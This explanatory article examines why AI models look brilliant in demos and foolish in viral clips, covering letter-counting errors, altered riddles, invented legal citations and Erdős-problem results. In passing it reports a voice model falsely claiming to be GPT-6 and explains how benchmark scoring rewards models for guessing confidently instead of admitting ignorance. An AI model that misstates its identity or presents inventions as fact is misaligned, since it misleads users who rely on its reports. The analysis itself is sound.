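# Viral AI failures and impressive AI demos as selected evidence about uneven capability

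## Uneven capability and the two kinds of example

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do some things that very few people can do, but they fail at some things that almost any literate adult finds trivial. Researchers describe such systems as jagged, meaning that their strengths and weaknesses do not follow what humans find easy or hard. As a result, people can find true examples of an AI system looking either brilliant or stupid, depending on which they want.

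Both kinds of example appeared in September 2026. At the start of the month OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems that runs up to research level. On 13 September the comedian Matt Husk, who posts as Husk, published a video in which ChatGPT tries to count the four E's in "seventeen". Viewers gleefully quoted the line "E, that's still three". The humour site The Poke, in *This hilarious video of ChatGPT’s struggle to spell ‘Seventeen’* (2026), shared the clip as a sign that the AI apocalypse might take a while.

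Husk's clip is a viral failure, meaning a widely shared transcript, screenshot or video of an AI system getting something easy wrong. The opposite kind of example is the demo, a published case of an AI system doing something impressive, which may come from its maker or from a user. OpenAI's announcement contains one. For more than a decade mathematicians knew that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart; Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped to bring it down to 186. (The FrontierMath score is neither of these, since it summarises a whole set of problems.)

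People infer a great deal from one striking example. In April 2026 Husk posted a voice chat in which ChatGPT says that "December" contains the letter X. The Poke's *This video of ChatGPT insisting that ‘December’ is spelt with X* (2026) reproduces the replies: one viewer sarcastically looked forward to losing a job to "this thing", and another concluded that all it does is lie. These viewers drew conclusions about the labour market or honesty in general from a spelling mistake. An enthusiast who concludes from AI's success with a theorem about primes that it is competent at everything else makes the same kind of inference. Whether either inference is sound depends first on what uneven capability is and where it comes from.

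### From the jagged frontier to jagged intelligence

The adjective "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a study by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues. They randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then the most capable model available), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. They circulated the results in September 2023. A journal version followed in March 2026, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute.

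About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks around developing a new product. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. The other half had to solve a business problem from company figures and interviews. Of those without AI, 84% reached the correct answer, against 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting. The study's summary describes consultants with AI as "19% less likely" to be correct, but the gap is about 19 percentage points. GPT-4 therefore helped with some tasks and hurt performance on another that professionals would have judged similarly difficult, and they found it hard to tell in advance which tasks it would help with. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two the "jagged technological frontier".

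Ethan Mollick, one of the team, compared the limits of AI's abilities to an invisible fortress wall in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. Some of the wall's towers jut out into the countryside, while others fold back towards the castle. Tasks farther from the centre are harder, and the AI can do those that lie inside the wall. Writing a sonnet and writing a poem of exactly 50 words seem equally hard, but GPT-4 did the first well and kept missing the word count on the second.

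Even in this experiment, the team selected the failure. Mollick recounts that they picked a business problem so that GPT-4 would give a wrong but convincing answer, and that finding such a problem was not easy. The fall from 84% correct is good evidence of what can happen when skilled people rely on AI outside the frontier, but it doesn't show how much of a consultant's work lies there.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of self-driving technology at Tesla, coined "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024, ten months after the consultants' working paper. He used it to describe how the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems yet "struggle with some very dumb problems". His example was a model that had just wrongly answered whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might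 have come across it. O'Toole (2026) recounts the exchange in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and concludes that the paper probably inspired the term. The meanings differ slightly, since the paper's frontier separates tasks on which AI helps people from tasks on which it harms their work, whereas Karpathy was describing the model by itself.

His sense of the term is now the common one. Metz (2026), in the New York Times article *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, found it in wide use among the people who build AI and those who study its effects. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things among people, but not among AI systems. One of her examples is a school maths problem about a boy who picks kiwis on three days. Researchers at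 Apple added an irrelevant remark that five of the kiwis were rather small. A child who can solve the original problem can usually solve the altered one, but every model the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems altered in this way.

### Jagged compared with whom?

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) calls jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric concept" because it is defined by comparison with humans. People are also better at some things than others, and a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth. A model is jagged when its strengths and weaknesses are in different places from ours.

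They also propose a way to measure it. For each task, take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely human scores spread:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 1 places the model one standard deviation above the average person. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's z values across all tasks, with extreme values capped, for instance at 3, so that one superhuman skill does not dominate the result. A system that beats or trails people by the same margin at everything has an index of 0.

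Morris and colleagues calculate this for two Google models. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, while human entrants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so z = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so z = −1.02. The index for the two tests is 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, for an index of 0.91. It was smoother mainly because it had improved so much on the puzzles.

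Two tasks are far too few to judge either model, and the authors offer the figures only as an illustration. The figures do show how much the comparison depends on which people serve as the baseline. The mathematics baseline consists of strong competitors, while the puzzle baseline consists of more ordinary participants. If both tests used ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have a larger lead in mathematics and a more jagged profile, even though the model was the same. Comparison with people also explains why some errors go viral and others do not. A miscount of the letters in "seventeen" surprises people because children can count them, while nobody shares a video of a person failing to multiply two six-digit numbers in their head. The surprise comes from human projection, the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is easy or hard for AI.

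### Why the profile is uneven

The most common explanation for uneven capability starts with how models are trained. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to a rewarded attempt. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy writes that this works well when the model can start afresh, make a great many attempts efficiently, and have each one rewarded automatically. Mathematics and programming meet these conditions. An answer is right or wrong, as Metz puts it, and code passes or fails its test, but no such automatic check exists for a short story or a philosophical argument. Karpathy therefore expects rapid progress on checkable tasks and slower progress on those that mix real-world knowledge, context and common sense. In a review of the year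 quoted by Willison (2025), he writes that training on automatically checkable rewards became a major new stage of model development during 2025.

Checkability cannot be the whole story, because counting letters is as easy to check as an equation. A few lines of code could reward a model for every correct count. Karpathy has since added a second factor, which is what developers choose to train. In a 2026 talk summarised by Dubach (2026), in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he described users as "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing" and cited the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A post of his that traeai reproduces names expected revenue as one thing that guides the choice. Businesses pay for working code and hardly anyone pays for letter counts, so on this view spelling gets little practice. (It also suffers from the way that models read text, in chunks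 called tokens that are often several letters long.)

The explanation also assumes that skills gained in training stay fairly close to the tasks trained on. Otherwise a model that had mastered research mathematics would also have learned to count. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, believes this assumption is correct, and Mitchell quotes him as saying that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". These judgements come from experienced practitioners and fit the pattern of strengths well, but they are not controlled tests. Morris and colleagues say only that reward-based training *may* increase jaggedness.

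### Runs, rates and access

A single example is easier to weigh when one knows how it was produced. A run is one attempt by a model at a prompt, and the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. Within hours of OpenAI launching a new voice model, GPT-Live, in July 2026, Husk asked it how many E's "seventeen" has. It answered two, according to Fanpage.it's *Il creator Husk sta già stressando il nuovo modello vocale di OpenAI*. In the September clip the answer was three. Upworthy's *Comedian Husk asks his AI tutor how many ‘E’s are in ‘seventeen.’* describes a later clip in which an animated AI tutor spells the word S-E-V-E-E-N and again answers three. These are at least three runs, possibly on three different models, and all of them gave wrong answers. They show that the error recurs, but no number of comic videos can establish how often the same question gets the answer "four".

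The success rate, the share of runs on a stated task that succeed, would settle the question. OpenAI gives similar figures for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% with up to four attempts at each.

Those extra attempts count toward the denominator, the number of attempts from which a shown example was taken. A genuine recording of Sol cracking a program on its fourth try would look the same as a recording of a first-time success.

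Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds at a task that it can sometimes do, and the two SRE-Bench figures give some indication of it. If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every attempt at every task, it would solve about 96% of tasks (1 − 0.441⁴) within four attempts. It actually solved 68.7%, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. It failed nearly a third of the tasks on all four attempts. The 12.8-point gap between its two scores comes from tasks that it can do but not reliably, and a single recording of one of those could make it look either capable or incapable. Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2% on the same test, so it also had tasks of this kind, but fewer that it failed every time.

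Access tier also matters, because free, paid, voice and agent products can give users different models. Husk, who has about two million followers according to CzechCrunch's *Baví miliony lidí tím, jak zesměšňuje AI*, makes his sketches with ChatGPT's voice mode. In one of them, it gives a time of more than ten minutes for a run that lasted a few seconds. Landymore's *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He’s Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, watched that clip during an interview and replied that "that voice model doesn't have the tools" to start a timer. Responding to a post by Karpathy about how differently people judge AI depending on the product they use, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than most people would assume. His remark predates GPT-Live, so it does not identify the model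 in the September video.

OpenAI reports Astra's best result at any effort setting, from either its research environment or its API, and warns that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly. The Poke doesn't name the model in the "seventeen" clip, so the clip and the FrontierMath score may come from different systems.

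## How letter-counting errors, riddle failures and invented facts arise

The model that miscounted the E's in Husk's September clip was apparently GPT-Live-1, an older model than GPT-6. The voice in the clip claims to be GPT-6, but Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reports that an OpenAI employee corrected this in a reply to Husk. GPT-Live can pass harder questions to one of OpenAI's strongest models, as Willison (2026) noted at its launch, but it did not do so here. Identifying the model doesn't explain why a system that can hold a fluent conversation miscounts the letters in a nine-letter word.

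Examples of models miscounting letters have gone viral every year since 2024. People also share examples of models giving a memorized answer to a riddle that has been changed, or making up facts. These failures have different causes, so each is evidence about different tasks.

### Letters inside tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed list, so the model does not take in text letter by letter. Tokenizers differ in where they cut. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives the usual split of "strawberry" as "st", "raw" and "berry", while CafeF's *OpenAI từng đặt tên bí danh cho model AI của mình* (2026), a Vietnamese news article, gives "str", "aw" and "berry" for GPT-4.

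The model then looks up each number in a table to get its embedding, a long list of values that training has adjusted to reflect how the token is used. Nothing in this step records that "berry" contains two R's. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) points out that the model may have no information about whether a token contains any letters at all. To count correctly, it must have learned the spelling of each token from other text, and a mistake about one token makes the total wrong.

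According to CafeF, the usual wrong answer was two because only two of the three tokens in "strawberry" contain an R, and the model counts those tokens instead of the letters. This explanation fits "strawberry" under either split, but it can't be the general rule. GPT-5 later counted three B's in "blueberry", which has only two B's and therefore at most two tokens containing one.

Developers accept this weakness because the alternatives require more computation. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) explains that a vocabulary of whole words would be enormous, and the model would have to estimate a probability for every word in it. Splitting text into single letters would give the model several times as many units to process. Some models do read single characters, and Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) note in *SyntaxBench* that these models do better on spelling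 tasks, but few companies build their main products on them.

### Why spelling the word out helps

Models can nevertheless spell words accurately, although they struggle to recognise single letters inside them, according to *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025). The paper concludes that they learn spelling out as a separate task. A model can therefore get round the counting problem by first writing s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y. The letters are then usually separate tokens, which the model can count because its earlier output becomes part of its input. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the right answer when a user asked them to list the letters and then count the R's in the list. OpenAI's o1-preview, code-named Strawberry, worked through the word and checked its answer without being asked to, but it took about 22 seconds.

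Running code avoids the problem more completely. A one-line program that counts the R's in "strawberry" works on the characters themselves and returns three every time. If the product lets the model run code, the model only has to write that line and copy the word into it.

Spelling the word first is less dependable, because the model can still miscount the letters. In a test in *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, a model wrote out all ten letters correctly, identified one R and then gave the count as two. GPT-Live similarly spelled "seventeen" correctly but gave a count of three.

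### What controlled tests found

The first systematic tests checked whether the errors went beyond the word *strawberry*. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tested a range of models on four simple questions about 500 random English words, such as how many characters a word has or how often a letter occurs in it. Every model struggled, and accuracy was often no better than on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics that people find much harder.

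In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of twelve small open models. They gave the models 10,000 questions of the form "how many p's are in apple?", with the correct answers split evenly between one, two and three. Each model had to answer immediately, without spelling anything out. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1".

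The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. The classifiers could often recover the correct count from the early and middle layers, but a few components in the last layers suppressed it in favour of a wrong answer. The models had learned a good deal about the letters in their tokens but failed to use it, so the popular explanation that a chatbot "can't see letters" is too simple, at least for these models. However, the models are small and a generation or more old, and people rarely make a chatbot answer in a single step.

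Larni and colleagues tested newer open models, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One task was to give the length of a word. When the models answered directly, they were right 97.7% of the time for words that form a single token and 46.2% of the time for words that take six or more. When they reasoned before answering, the corresponding figures were 100% and 75%.

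Words with more tokens are also longer, so length must account for some of this fall. For a cleaner comparison, the team made a random string of the same length as each English word. If the models failed because a string was unfamiliar, this gibberish should have been harder. But only 25 of 197 comparisons across all the tasks showed a statistically reliable difference, and gibberish was easier in 23 of them. Random letters break into shorter tokens (1.9 characters on average, against 3.2 for English), so the model receives more of the individual letters. The other 172 comparisons showed no reliable difference, so tokens are only part of the explanation.

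Among three Qwen3.5 models, accuracy on word length rose from 69.8% to 88.0% to 95.8% as parameters increased from 2 to 27 billion. But on a much harder task, copying out the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words, the best model scored 6.75%. These tests did not include the largest commercial models.

### The record from "strawberry" to "seventeen"

In 2024, most models answered that "strawberry" has two R's. *AI Overview jokes*, a February 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, showed Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, naming aluminum as the only element that ends in "um" but not "ium", although platinum is another.

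OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with benchmark results that included a Harvard-MIT mathematics tournament. That evening, Sherwood News reports, Kieran Healy posted GPT-5's claim that "blueberry" has three B's, an answer it repeated however often he objected. Altman later said that the router, the component that chooses which model handles a question, had been broken, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

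The blogger Max Woolf (minimaxir, 2025) then put the "strawberry" question to ten models 100 times each, a check that viral failures rarely get. Nine models were right every time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes answered two or four. He then ran the "blueberry" question 274 times. Most models were still right every time, even without a separate reasoning step, but GPT-5 Chat was often wrong. In one answer it spelled the word "blueberrby", which added a third B. The result was the same through OpenAI's own programming interface, so the broken router can't explain the errors.

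Woolf suspected that developers had added the "strawberry" question to their training data. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence for this. Its earlier screenshots, from November 2025, show the leading models answering the plain question correctly but failing on slight variations. Google's Gemini, for example, answered wrongly when "strawberry" contained an extra R and a stray parenthesis. These examples were selected, but according to the paper they took only a few attempts to find.

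The same pattern continued the following spring. On 28 April 2026 the official ChatGPT account announced that the chatbot could "at long last" count the R's in "strawberry". A user replied with a screenshot in which it counted one R in "cranberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba* (2026) describes the reporter's own test of both words with GPT-5.5. The model answered correctly for "strawberry" but counted two R's in "cranberry", which has three. In May, AI Overviews found two P's in "Google", an error covered in PC Gamer's *There are two 'P's in the word Google*. TechRound lists other errors from the same days, including an R in "poop" and a spelling of "journalism" with a D. A similar case involving "seventeen" followed in September.

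Developers have fixed models' answers to the famous question faster than they have fixed the underlying skill, so a model can still fail when asked about a new fruit. An error by one model, at one time, in one product is also weak evidence about other models, since most of those Woolf tested in August 2025 could count the B's.

Letter-counting errors show that a model is weak at exact work on characters and can fail to notice when such work calls for spelling a word out or running code. They are a good reason not to trust a chatbot with crosswords, anagrams, serial numbers or character limits if it can't run code. They have almost no bearing on summarising a report, translating a document or finding a proof, because those tasks depend on what the tokens mean and hardly ever on how they are spelled.

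### Familiar riddles with a changed detail

*Decoding Stumpers* (2023) tested models with an old riddle in which a father dies in a traffic accident and his injured son is rushed to hospital, where the surgeon cries out that the boy is "my son". The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. If someone rewrites the riddle to state that the surgeon is the boy's father, a model that replies "his mother" has answered the old riddle, since the new version already says who the surgeon is.

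Models probably give the stock answer to altered riddles because of how they learn. A famous riddle appears many times in the training text, nearly always followed by the same answer, and training on next-word prediction strengthens that continuation each time. The altered version shares almost all its words with the original, so the stock answer remains a very likely continuation unless the changed detail outweighs the shared wording. In ordinary writing, a small difference in wording usually doesn't change the meaning, so ignoring it does no harm, but in an altered riddle it changes the answer.

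Researchers noticed early that models handled reworded puzzles better than substantially changed ones. In one puzzle in *BRAINTEASER* (2023), a man calls his dog from across a river and the dog crosses without getting wet. The models chose the correct answer, that the river was frozen, for both the original and a rephrased version, but all of them failed when a new story called for the same reasoning.

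Errors on the kiwi problem, from the Apple study in which irrelevant remarks lowered every model's score, arise in a similar way. In The Yale Review's account, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The remark that five of them are small doesn't affect the total. A model that subtracts the five and answers 185 has treated the remark as the kind of step that school problems usually contain.

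*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on well-known logic puzzles with altered terms and found that, more often than not, they kept their old reasoning. In one study, the boat in the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river had three secure compartments, but ChatGPT ignored them and shuttled the animals back and forth as usual. Later, at about the time of GPT-5.2, a reporter tried some altered puzzles by hand for SlashGear's *4 Simple Questions ChatGPT Still Can't Answer*. One was the riddle of two guards, one truthful and one a liar, changed to say which was which. ChatGPT still proposed the classic question about what the other guard would say, which works but is unnecessary when one can simply ask the honest guard.

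These are a few informal trials by someone trying to trip the system up, whereas *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) measured accuracy across nine models. They averaged 84.9% on genuine riddles but only 50.7% on "riddle riddles", questions that look like riddles but call for a plain, literal answer. All nine did worse on the second kind. So newer models still fall for the trick about half the time.

The same study tested how much the models had memorised by showing them the first 40% of each genuine riddle. The models reproduced the rest almost word for word for up to 43% of the riddles. Those that remembered more riddles also solved more of them (correlation 0.88). This correlation comes from only nine models, and a better model might both remember more and reason better. Even so, the finding weakens the enthusiast's evidence as much as the sceptic's, because solving a famous riddle is poor evidence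 of reasoning if the answer was in the training text.

Failures on altered riddles show that models tend to answer the usual question when the actual one is slightly different. This matters for any job in which one unusual detail overturns the normal procedure, such as reviewing a contract with one clause that departs from the standard form. It may also matter when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash. These failures are much weaker evidence about routine cases, where the usual answer is correct, or about problems so new that no stock answer exists.

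### Why models invent facts

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Some of the best-known examples come from court cases. In Mata v. Avianca in 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of these was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", which names a real airline and has the usual form of a case name.

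*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by three OpenAI researchers and one from Georgia Tech, starts from that resemblance and treats the problem as one of classifying statements as true or false. Legal citations follow a strict form, with two parties, a volume, a page, a court and a year, and a model can learn the form from thousands of examples. But no rule determines which passengers have sued which airlines, so a model that has not memorised a case cannot tell from the form whether it is real. When false statements look just like true ones, a model trained to produce likely text will produce some of both.

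This explains errors after the first stage of training, but developers then train models further and could teach them to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers mostly don't do this because the tests the industry uses to compare models reward guessing. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test, and its best guess on the other 40 is right one time in ten. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 64 and looks like the better model, even though it has made 36 false statements.

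Taking points off for errors reverses the order. If a wrong answer costs c points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right is worth, on average,

p − c(1 − p)

If a wrong answer loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right has a positive expected score only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty, any guess that might be right raises the expected score. With a penalty of one point, a guess raises it only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and the guessing model in the example drops from 64 points to 28. An invented precedent harms a lawyer far more than a blank, so a suitable test of legal research would set c high. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing the scoring of the existing benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards. They think that adding a few special tests for hallucination would not be enough.

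People who rate answers during training may also encourage models to invent facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hesitant one, so a model can earn more reward for a plausible invention than for admitting it doesn't know.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also presents a more pessimistic account. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024, under their formal definition, that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. If so, the practical aim is to manage and disclose errors. But the proof is little help in predicting how often a model will invent a court case. For that, it matters more whether models have a usable signal of their own uncertainty, and the same paper cites evidence that they do. Larger models are fairly good at judging how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice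 and true-or-false questions. A model with such a signal could often decline to answer when unsure, which supports the view that incentives are a large part of the problem.

The newer record is mixed and mostly informal. SlashGear's reporter thought invented sources had become much less common in ChatGPT over the previous year. But when asked why Claire and Allison hug at the end of *The Breakfast Club*, ChatGPT explained the meaning of a hug that doesn't take place. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* claimed state-of-the-art factuality for GPT-6 Astra. This is the company's own claim, and even the most factually accurate model available can still make many errors.

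Invented facts show that a model is weak on details that are rare in its training text and that it cannot look up, such as citations, dates and quotations. Google's 2024 advice to put glue on pizza was a different failure, because the system was repeating a joke from the web. Invented facts are a reason to check every reference, but they are much weaker evidence about tasks whose results people or programs check anyway. An invented legal precedent can reach a judge, whereas running a program's tests usually exposes its errors.

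### Does explaining an error excuse it?

When Healy's "blueberry" post reached Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a surprising number of commenters dismissed it, arguing that models read tokens and so fundamentally can't count letters. A sceptic may reasonably suspect that every technical explanation of an error serves as a reason to disregard the error.

The commenters were wrong on the facts. Healy had asked several times with the word formatted in different ways, including ways that make single letters into tokens, and GPT-5 still answered three. Most of the other models Woolf tested had no trouble, even though they process text as tokens too. Woolf also thought it "objectively silly" to advertise PhD-level ability in a system that can't count letters. A jagged system can have both that ability and that weakness, but a company that advertises the ability without mentioning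 the weakness has left out something its customers need to know.

A correct explanation would not excuse the error, which harms a user just as much whatever its cause. If anything, knowing the cause adds to the developer's responsibility, because it makes the failure predictable. Google called counting within words "a known challenge". The argument about guessing doesn't excuse errors either. Kalai and colleagues partly blame the industry's leaderboards, and three of the four work for OpenAI, which competes on them. OpenAI can't rewrite every public benchmark, but it decides what its own training rewards.

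The explanation should change how far people generalise from the error. It gives a sceptic reason to predict that "cranberry" will cause trouble after "strawberry" has been fixed, but no reason to predict that the same model will fail at translation. For "seventeen", it also points to a specific fault in the product. Husk asked the OpenAI employee why voice mode had not passed the question to a stronger model after the user challenged the answer, and the employee replied that this was a "good point". As Landymore observes, the reply may clear GPT-6 of blame, but few users will know which model they are talking to or when they are switched to another.

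## How an impressive demo is made

Users stumble on viral failures or go looking for them, while a demo takes more work. In the best-documented cases, the model did generate the output shown, but viewers can't see what people did before and after. The publisher picks the task, may run the model many times, coach it, or cut the recording, and may not check that the result is what the announcement claims. Any of these choices can make a demo look much better than what an ordinary user would get from the same model.

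### Choosing the task

Many of the most celebrated AI results of the past year are solutions to Erdős problems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed hundreds of questions and offered cash prizes for solving some of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has collected them on a public website since 2023. By September 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved.

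Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the FrontierMath tests, says in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the Erdős problems, unlike the Millennium Prize Problems, vary widely. Many never attracted much attention and were solved with modest effort, while others became central to whole fields. For this reason, Bloom has criticised using his list to measure AI. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the problems AI solved were obscure, that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website appeared, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They name three exceptions, numbers 90, 146 and 183, which were famous and had been the subject of many papers. A headline saying that AI has solved an Erdős problem could refer to an obscure problem or a famous one.

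The subject matter also favours the models. Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that these fields have proved more accessible to language models than other parts of mathematics. A model's results on even a random sample from Bloom's list would therefore probably overstate its ability in mathematics as a whole.

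Solved tasks can also be hard to count. In May 2026 a team at Google DeepMind announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom checked the nine and found that they were formal statements, some of them only parts or variants of a problem. The nine statements came from seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously resolved four of those. For problem 138 it had settled only a variant, and the original problem remains open.

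To get around this, Bloom chose 68 problems in August 2026, before anyone ran the test. He wanted those that looked hardest and most interesting, and required that a human's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He calls the choice "very personal and subjective", and seven of the 68 concern one of his favourite topics, sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. He estimates that AI had solved only three to five problems of this calibre before he made the list.

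OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the original FrontierMath but 3% on Bloom's selection. Both figures are accurate. The older test's problems have answers their authors already know, whereas nobody had solved Bloom's 68 problems.

### Counting the attempts

OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 is an early example of good practice in disclosing how a demo was selected. The best-known sample was a news story about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which the model continued from a two-sentence prompt. OpenAI picked it from ten tries and published that number with it. The chosen sample still contained an error, calling the unicorns "four-horned". *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that getting a good sample took a few tries. It reported that about half of the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects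 such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and that the model could perform poorly on highly technical ones.

OpenAI admitted in a footnote to "some meta-cherry-picking", because its staff had also chosen by hand which samples to display. A count of ten tries covers one prompt and omits any others whose results the staff did not show. The researchers believed the samples were still fairly representative. Readers could soon check this, because OpenAI released about 250,000 samples for each model version and setting.

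Epoch's test on Bloom's 68 problems, published in September 2026, gives a much fuller record. Five models each made one attempt at every problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. They had no human guidance or internet access, but they could use an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. To score, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

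A pre-release version of Astra solved two problems, disproving number 74 for $218 and proving number 126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved problem 1, but Adamczewski and Bloom left this solution out of the score because it cost $405, which was over the $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch tracked its spending using Sol's, which were about half as high. This gave Astra nearly twice the intended budget.

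Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and reported those as well. Counting every attempt, Astra's record was as follows.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

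Astra solved five problems at least once. The cheapest successful attempts, one for each problem, cost $1,586 in total, so a publisher could truthfully announce that a model had solved five significant open problems for under $1,600. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, and the 14 successful ones accounted for roughly 2% of that total.

Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution on the fixed budget at roughly $10,000, which they think one might call modest for an important open problem. The larger sum doesn't make the achievement a failure. But the two totals measure different things, and someone deciding whether to spend $300 on a problem needs to know about the failed attempts.

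The repeated attempts also show how reliably Astra solves each problem. It solved problem 74 every time and problem 548 once in three tries, but a reader couldn't tell this from the two finished proofs.

Both enthusiasts and sceptics can therefore cite the same experiment. An enthusiast can point to problem 1, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and which he called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every possible selection adds up to a different total. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and Erdős conjectured that no set of the same size could have a largest number smaller than theirs by more than a constant factor. Astra disproved this. A sceptic can quote 2 out of 68, or the 172 attempts that produced nothing.

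The low score may understate what a model can do, since it may find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. The score is also out of date as a guide to which problems are within reach. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the test, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs that OpenAI made that month. That count isn't a success rate, because Epoch lists solutions from anyone, by any method, and outsiders don't know how many attempts failed.

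### Human help

Much of the early progress on Erdős problems came from hobbyists and students using models that anyone can pay for. Quanta Magazine describes how two friends in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving batches of problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They found the model made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved. Barreto says they learned to word their prompts so that the model would mistake a problem for an easier one, which he calls "gaslighting".

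Price also developed a routine in which he asked a chatbot for a solution, had a fresh instance check it, and repeated this until he had something that looked workable. On 4 January 2026 the pair had a solution to problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers are divisible by others. Barreto used another AI tool, Aristotle, to certify the logic, and a third person had ChatGPT write up the result.

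None of this help was mathematical in the usual sense. Price studied some mathematics at college but left before finishing, and he says he doesn't understand enough to verify the solutions he obtains. So it would be wrong to conclude that people did the hard part, or to expect the same result from pasting the problem into a chat window. The demo shows what the model can do when someone has worked out how to ask, keeps rejecting its bad answers, and knows where to find a checker.

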